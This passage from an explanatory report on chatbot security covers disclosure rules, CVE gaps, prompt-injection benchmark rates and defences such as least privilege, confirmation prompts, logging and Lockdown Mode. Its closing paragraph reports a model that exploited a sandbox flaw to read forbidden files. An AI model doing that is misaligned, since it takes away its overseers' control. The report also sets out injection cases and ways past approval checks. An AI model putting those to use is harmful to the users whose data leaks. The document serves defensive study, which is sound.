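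Some exposed data may also fall outside the legal definitions. The Maine form refers to a name or other identifier "in combination with" further information, which suggests that a name alone is not enough. Tenable (2026) found that Yuma AI's chatbot, which several online shops use, would give a customer's purchases and shipping address to any visitor who supplied that customer's email address or an order number. Strangers could do harm with a home address, but whether its exposure would require a notice depends on each state's law. Tenable's advisory reports the flaw but no theft, and lists "No known solution".

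Uzonyi's case is a more serious example of the same problem. He believed he had received a stranger's medical information, and he notes that a leak of health data can create a duty to notify. But OpenAI did not confirm that the information was genuine, and the model may have invented it, in which case there was nobody to notify. If it was real, a patient had a strong interest in being told, but only OpenAI had the records to identify that patient.

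The fine for failing to report a leak can be small. South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI only about $3,000 for not properly reporting the ChatGPT leak of March 2023. Bad publicity surely hurt a company of that size more than the fine did, and reporting a leak makes bad publicity more likely.

### How a flaw reaches the public

Most chatbot security flaws became public because a researcher found them, reported them privately, waited for a fix and then published. The Meta AI bug that exposed users' prompts followed this pattern. The press reported it in July 2025, almost six months after Meta's first fix, which Çıtak (2025) dates to 24 January.

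Companies that pay for reports of security flaws usually attach conditions. In July 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and up to $20,000 for the most serious. Researchers had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. In return, OpenAI promised "safe harbor", meaning it would treat research that followed the rules as legitimate and not as an attack.

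Under one rule that applies to suspected leaks between users, a researcher who came across other people's data had to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. This protects the people whose data leaked, but it leaves the researcher with little evidence if a reviewer closes the report as not reproducible, as happened to Uzonyi.

Researchers are not free to publish a report just because it was rejected, since Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* also cover duplicates and reports that a reviewer has marked as out of scope or not applicable. For new public programmes, Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure, in which the company and the researcher agree on when to publish and how much. Bugcrowd tells researchers in its documentation to expect nondisclosure if a programme's policy is unstated or ambiguous. It has also written that it tries to talk customers out of nondisclosure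 for public programmes, but will support them if they insist.

Because of these terms, requilence emailed OpenAI directly in 2025 about the strange audio transcripts. The researcher understood the terms as a ban on publishing anything, even after a fix. An OpenAI security employee replied on Hacker News that in practice the company was happy for researchers to publish once it had fixed a problem. The 2024 rules were not a permanent ban, but 90 days was only a target, and the rules gave researchers no right to publish if OpenAI missed it.

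The outcome of that case also supports both sides. OpenAI's security team replied the morning after requilence published a warning, evidently because of the publicity. But the warning was wrong, and keeping it confidential for longer would have spared ChatGPT's users a false alarm.

Uzonyi reported the problem through OpenAI's bounty programme, and the restrictions on what he could say continued after the repair. While OpenAI was still analysing the problem, it allowed him to state only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". He had already written a paper, which he marked as not to be circulated until he received written approval. The case eventually became public on Bugcrowd's page, but without OpenAI's account of the cause. Uzonyi wants bounty programmes to give people who report serious privacy failures a definite timetable for publication after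 the repair.

The usual argument for secrecy is that attackers could use the details before a fix is ready. OpenAI (2025) gives this reason in its policy on CVEs and promises to work out a disclosure date with the researcher afterwards. The argument is good until the flaw is fixed but much weaker after that, particularly for a hosted chatbot. When OpenAI fixes ChatGPT on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once, whereas many customers who install software themselves keep running the old version for months, and a detailed report could endanger them. There can still be reasons to wait, for instance if engineers are looking for the same flaw elsewhere or if the details could identify a patient.

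### What the public records leave out

Several public lists can be used to estimate how often chatbots fail, but each has its own bias. The AI Incident Database relies on press reports, so it can include a funny failure that harmed nobody but not a serious flaw that a company repaired quietly. Its entry on the Tahoe, *Incident 622*, describes the chatbot as having "humorously agreed" to the sale. The OECD's incident monitor also draws on news coverage, and it still lists the stolen ChatGPT account of January 2024 under a headline about a data leak.

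OWASP's periodic round-ups are more technical but highly selective. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) describes its round-up for 1 January to 11 April 2026 as "not designed to be an exhaustive report". The next, for April to June, contains six selected cases. Because editors choose the cases, the number of entries cannot show whether attacks are becoming more common.

The early 2026 round-up also mixes different kinds of event. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes three of its cases. Attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into Mexican government agencies and expose about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. Researchers showed that an AI agent on Google's cloud service by default had more access than it needed. A breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI laboratories, was linked to compromised versions of the software tool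 LiteLLM. In SC Media's account, none of the three involved a member of the public persuading a company's chatbot to do something.

Cases like these often have no CVE. The attackers in Mexico used Claude and ChatGPT as tools, which did not reveal a flaw in either product that a catalogue could list. SC Media reports that many of the risks in the round-up came from poor configuration, excessive permissions and design faults, not traditional software bugs. The OWASP GenAI Security Project gives CVE references for the third quarter of 2026 only "where available".

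Company policy can keep flaws in hosted chatbots out of the CVE catalogue. OpenAI can assign CVEs for its own products, but it generally does so only for software it distributes to others, not for problems on its servers. That leaves out most flaws in ChatGPT. Microsoft, however, assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, even though it fixed that flaw on its own servers.

This policy distorts comparisons between products. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports a survey of code repositories in which the workflow tool n8n had the most security advisories among AI projects, with 57, followed by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with 22. The top five were all coding agents or frameworks for building agents, which people install and run themselves. They may well be riskier than a shop's chatbot because they can run programs, but they also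 have public records of versions and fixes, which a hosted chatbot lacks.

Prompt injection would be hard to catalogue even if every company tried. A CVE entry normally lists a product, the versions that have the flaw and the version that fixes it. This worked well for redis-py, the library behind the March 2023 leak, because a programmer could check which version a server was running and install a newer one.

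A model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions has no such boundary between versions. Suppose a planted instruction works in 8% of attempts on one version of a model and in 1% on the next. The newer version is better, but a catalogue that listed it as unaffected would be wrong, because an attacker can keep trying. A different wording might also work more often, and nobody can test every wording.

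The rate also depends on much more than the model. Two shops could use the same version with different system prompts, tools and documents, and an instruction that did nothing to one shop's chatbot might make the other's send emails. An operator can change any of these without changing the model's version number. Some of the software around the models also changes quickly. Help Net Security reports that seven of the projects in the survey released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours.

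OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its bounty rules, which exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its separate *Safety Bug Bounty* also excludes jailbreaks, but it may accept other flaws that could directly harm users if there are "discrete remediation steps". This is reasonable, since engineers can close a report only if they know what would count as a fix. But it also means that bug reports and CVEs are a poor record of the weakness that practitioners rank first among the risks of language models.

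A missing check in ordinary code is much easier to record, even when it makes prompt injection worse. The website plugins that accepted forged conversation histories had version numbers, and their makers could have released a fixed version for site owners to install. Meta's failure to compare two email addresses was just as clearly a bug, but it was on Meta's own servers, and the public learned how it worked from letters to state attorneys general.

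## What limits the damage when a chatbot is manipulated?

Comparing two email addresses would have stopped the Instagram takeovers, no matter how the attackers worded their requests. In most of the other cases, a control would also have prevented the failure or limited it.

| Case | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dealership chatbot agrees to sell a car for $1 | No power to commit the dealer to a price | Contained the failure: the chatbot apparently had no such power, and the dealer kept the car |
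| Empty prompts to ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI's audio bug in 2025 | Rejection of empty input with a clear error | Would have prevented the strange replies and the suspicion of a leak |
| Instagram takeovers | An identity check in fixed code, so that resets go only to an address already on file | Would have stopped the takeovers |
| ChatGPT leak of March 2023, and Meta AI's exposed prompts | Separation of users' data, with a check that each record belongs to the person requesting it | Would have stopped both |
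| Website plugins that accepted forged conversation histories | Storage of the history on the plugin maker's server | Stops the forgery, but not ordinary direct prompt injection |
| Phishing message in bunq's assistant | Withholding payment descriptions that the question doesn't require | Would have stopped the attack for many questions |
| EchoLeak and ShadowLeak | Limits on where the assistant can send data | Would have contained the attack: the model is misled, but the data stays put |

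None of these controls depends on the model detecting a trick, and several take little work to add. An error message for empty input, for example, would have saved two people weeks of suspicion, though it would inconvenience any developer who deliberately sends no message so that the chatbot speaks first.

Naming the right control after an exploit is easier than building one without gaps. When Aim Security found EchoLeak, Microsoft already limited where Copilot could send data, but the limit had an exception for one of Microsoft's own services. The table leaves out Air Canada because its chatbot gave a wrong answer about the airline's fares without anyone manipulating it.

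### Two lines of defence

An operator can make the model harder to manipulate or limit what a manipulated model can do. In the shop with the late parcel, a model that is hard to manipulate would refuse to approve a $500 refund for a $5 delivery charge. A limit would be a line in the payment code that caps the refund at what the customer paid for delivery. With that cap, a customer who fools the model gains at most $5.

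The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends relying mainly on limits on what a chatbot can do. In a December 2025 post for the centre, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. Models lack a boundary between instructions and data, and researchers try to supply one by marking outside text as data, training models to prioritize real instructions, or detecting planted ones. David C thinks such methods can make attacks less likely to succeed, but he warns against any product sold with the claim that it can "stop" prompt injection. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

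He concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also fears that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the flaw rare. No similar wave of losses from prompt injection was on public record by late 2026, but SQL injection also took more than ten years to peak.

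### How well do models resist prompt injection?

AI laboratories publish test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, a model from mid-2026, for resistance to prompt injection. The main benchmark came from Anthropic, the security firm Gray Swan and two government bodies that test AI, one British and one American. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios in which the model writes code, calls tools or operates a graphical interface. It replaced an older benchmark that had become too easy for Claude models.

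Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent, which reads and clicks through web pages for a user. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in any of 129 test scenarios. That is a remarkable result, but "solved" is too strong. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations such an agent might meet, it could still be vulnerable in about 2% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a point about a different kind of test that also applies here: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

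OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from an update of 3 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the related model Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Against Sol, indirect attacks therefore succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones, though the two tests may have differed in other ways too.

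These numbers don't show that Opus 5 is safer than GPT-5.6, because the two companies used different attacks, and the results depend heavily on the attacker. When OpenAI tested an older model, GPT-5.1, with both GPT-Red and human testers, GPT-Red found a successful indirect attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans found one in 13%.

The setting in which a model is deployed matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts to manipulate it in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length first, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that single attempts against its successor, Opus 4.8, worked 7.03% of the time in a coding environment, and that safeguards around the model reduced this to 2.09%. Either the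 attacks on coding agents had improved between the two tests or the newer model was weaker in that setting. In either case, a company choosing a model for its support chatbot would learn little from the coding figure.

Models may also behave differently because they can tell they are being tested, as Irarrázaval's assistant Fiu did after a few hundred hostile emails. The figures are also slightly dated, since both companies have released newer models since the summer. The system card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* has its own section on prompt injection.

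### Why a low failure rate is not enough

According to Fullpath's figures, roughly 30 of 3,000 attempts to make the dealership chatbot say silly things worked, or about 1%. If each attempt to manipulate a chatbot has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

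If each attempt has a success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance at a 1% success rate, and about 347 at the 0.2% measured for Opus 5. Cutting the rate to a fifth means the attacker needs about five times as many attempts, which is a real obstacle for someone writing each message by hand but a minor one if a program writes them.

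The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but published results for repeated attempts show that this is far from true. The figures for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured after more attempts | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | About 3% |
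| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | About 7% |
| Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, the same test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances in every row, most of all when there are many attempts. This is probably because a model is weak in some situations and strong in others, which an average hides. In an extreme case, if a model always failed in 1% of situations and never in the rest, a hundred attempts in the same situation would be no better than one. Even so, attacks eventually succeeded in more than half of the scenarios in the Opus 4.5 test, and safeguards for Opus 4.6 only lowered the share after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

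Attempts may also not be independent, because an attacker can learn from the chatbot's refusals and adjust the next message. The hundredth attempt may then be much better than the first. The operator can block an account after a few suspicious messages. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a limit of five attempts would hold the attacker's overall chance to about 5%, provided that he couldn't open another account.

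An attacker who doesn't care which victim he reaches doesn't need to target the same person repeatedly. If he sends one email to 100,000 people whose assistants each obey it 0.2% of the time, he can expect 200 successes on average. If all the victims use the same product, the outcomes will probably be similar. The average would still be 200, but a single well-chosen email might work on far more assistants or on none.

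The probability that a company will suffer a breach depends on these percentages, but also on how many people attack it and on what the model can do once an attack succeeds.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. For example, a customer might manipulate an online shop's chatbot into requesting a stranger's order. The server's code can check whether the order belongs to the logged-in account and return nothing if it doesn't, so the chatbot has no order details to reveal.

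*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) gives official advice along these lines. Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with five other agencies, together representing the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US National Security Agency announced the guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026), and CISA followed the next day (CISA, 2026). By then, the Instagram takeovers had been going on for about two weeks and Meta hadn't noticed.

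One invented scenario in the guidance is fairly close to the Meta case. A company's agent handles support tickets and can look up accounts, but the company checks its permissions only when it starts up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component from another supplier can then use account-management functions that should require a fresh check for every request. Because the company hasn't separated this agent from its other agents, the attacker then reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds. Meta's fault was simpler, but a check at each reset would have fixed the problem in both cases.

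ASD's ACSC and its partners also say that companies grant too much access because they want to reduce friction. In another of their scenarios, a purchasing agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts so that it never has to stop and ask. Narrow permissions add friction. A shop's chatbot may be unable to see an order that a customer placed as a guest, and it will not help somebody asking about a spouse's parcel. Staff then have to handle these requests, which is work the chatbot was meant to save them.

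For assistants that read strangers' text, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Maria's assistant could read her salary file until it opened the stranger's email, and would then lose access because the stranger has none. The rule would have prevented most of the thefts that researchers demonstrated on assistants, but an assistant that reads outside mail all day would have hardly any privileges left.

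Designers can try to let the main model keep its privileges by giving a stranger's text to a separate model with no access to anything private. OpenAI did this for web browsing in ChatGPT, but Tenable bypassed the protection because the separate model's answer went back into the main conversation. Under a strict rule that a model loses its privileges when it reads a stranger's text, the main model would also have to lose them when it reads that answer.

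The Five Eyes agencies go further than any of these measures by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be dropped instead of automated. A company that followed this advice would not let a model reset passwords or read its staff's email. Many companies already allow both, so the more detailed advice on permissions will probably have more influence.

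### Human confirmation

Software can also pause before a tool runs, show a person the proposed action and continue only if that person approves. The agencies recommend this for actions that are hard to reverse or could do serious harm if done in error, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. They say the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the model decided, an attacker could manipulate it into skipping approval.

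An employee who takes 30 seconds to confirm each of 200 requests a day spends an hour and forty minutes on approvals. The bigger problem is approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without looking. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, this employee will meet one about every 50 working days, after thousands of harmless requests for which a quick approval was the right answer. The guidance doesn't discuss this problem, but requiring approval only for high-impact actions is the obvious way to reduce it.

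A confirmation step also helps only if the screen shows the relevant fact, such as that an email address is new to the account. But software that can display that fact could block the reset automatically.

A confirmation prompt appears only where the designers expected danger. Check Point's researchers sent a patient's name out of ChatGPT without any request for approval, because the software didn't classify the action as a data transfer.

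The agencies suggest having several AI agents approve moderately important actions, and adding a human approver for the most serious ones. This reduces how much people have to review, but agents built on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a second or third approval may add little protection beyond the first. An attacker's text could also reach the approving agents. Approval by other agents is therefore useful as an extra safeguard but a poor choice for the final one.

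### Logging

Logs can help operators stop an attack sooner, though they don't prevent it. David C advises recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to succeed, so operators may see a series of failed tool calls before one works.

Early detection could have prevented most of the Instagram account takeovers. If an alert had ended the abuse after a week, attackers would have taken over about 3,200 accounts at the average daily rate, instead of more than 20,000. The number would probably have been even lower if the takeovers started slowly.

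Detailed agent logs are large, repetitive and hard to search, as ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge. They also contain customers' private conversations, so they need as much protection as the data the chatbot can reach. An attack may not look suspicious in the logs, because when an attacker works through a confused deputy, they show a trusted agent doing something it has permission to do. To be useful, the logs have to record whose request the agent was carrying out.

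The agent must not be able to change the log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks an agent that installs updates to also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes them, because it has write access to the whole file system and nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to order this. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

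### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a ready-made limit of this kind, called Lockdown Mode, to people who use ChatGPT with sensitive information. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations such as large companies, schools and healthcare providers. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and smaller businesses. The setting is optional, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users.

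ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts the last of Willison's three conditions for data theft, a way to send the data out. ChatGPT can normally fetch a live web page, and the request can carry private information to whoever runs the site. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off or restricts images in replies, Deep Research, live connectors, file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites.

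Earlier demonstrations used several of these features. ShadowLeak relied on Deep Research, and Zenity's poisoned document relied on a connector to Google Drive. Neither attack would have been possible with these features off, although an instruction planted in a file or a stored page might still distort an answer.

Willison (2026) approved of the design because its restrictions are fixed and don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also mislead. He also concluded that if ChatGPT needs such a mode, its default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI nearly concedes this, writing that some network features carry risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. It now labels those features "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them.

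Lockdown Mode removes features that are among the main reasons to connect ChatGPT to anything, and the people with the most sensitive files may need those features most. Administrators of company accounts can therefore keep particular apps, and particular actions within them, working. Each exception may reopen a path for stolen data to leave, as the exception for a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak.

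Fixed limits can also fail if the software that enforces them has flaws. Check Point, for example, found two ways to get data out of ChatGPT's code container. The model may even find a flaw by itself. Anthropic reports that during outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a vulnerability in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.
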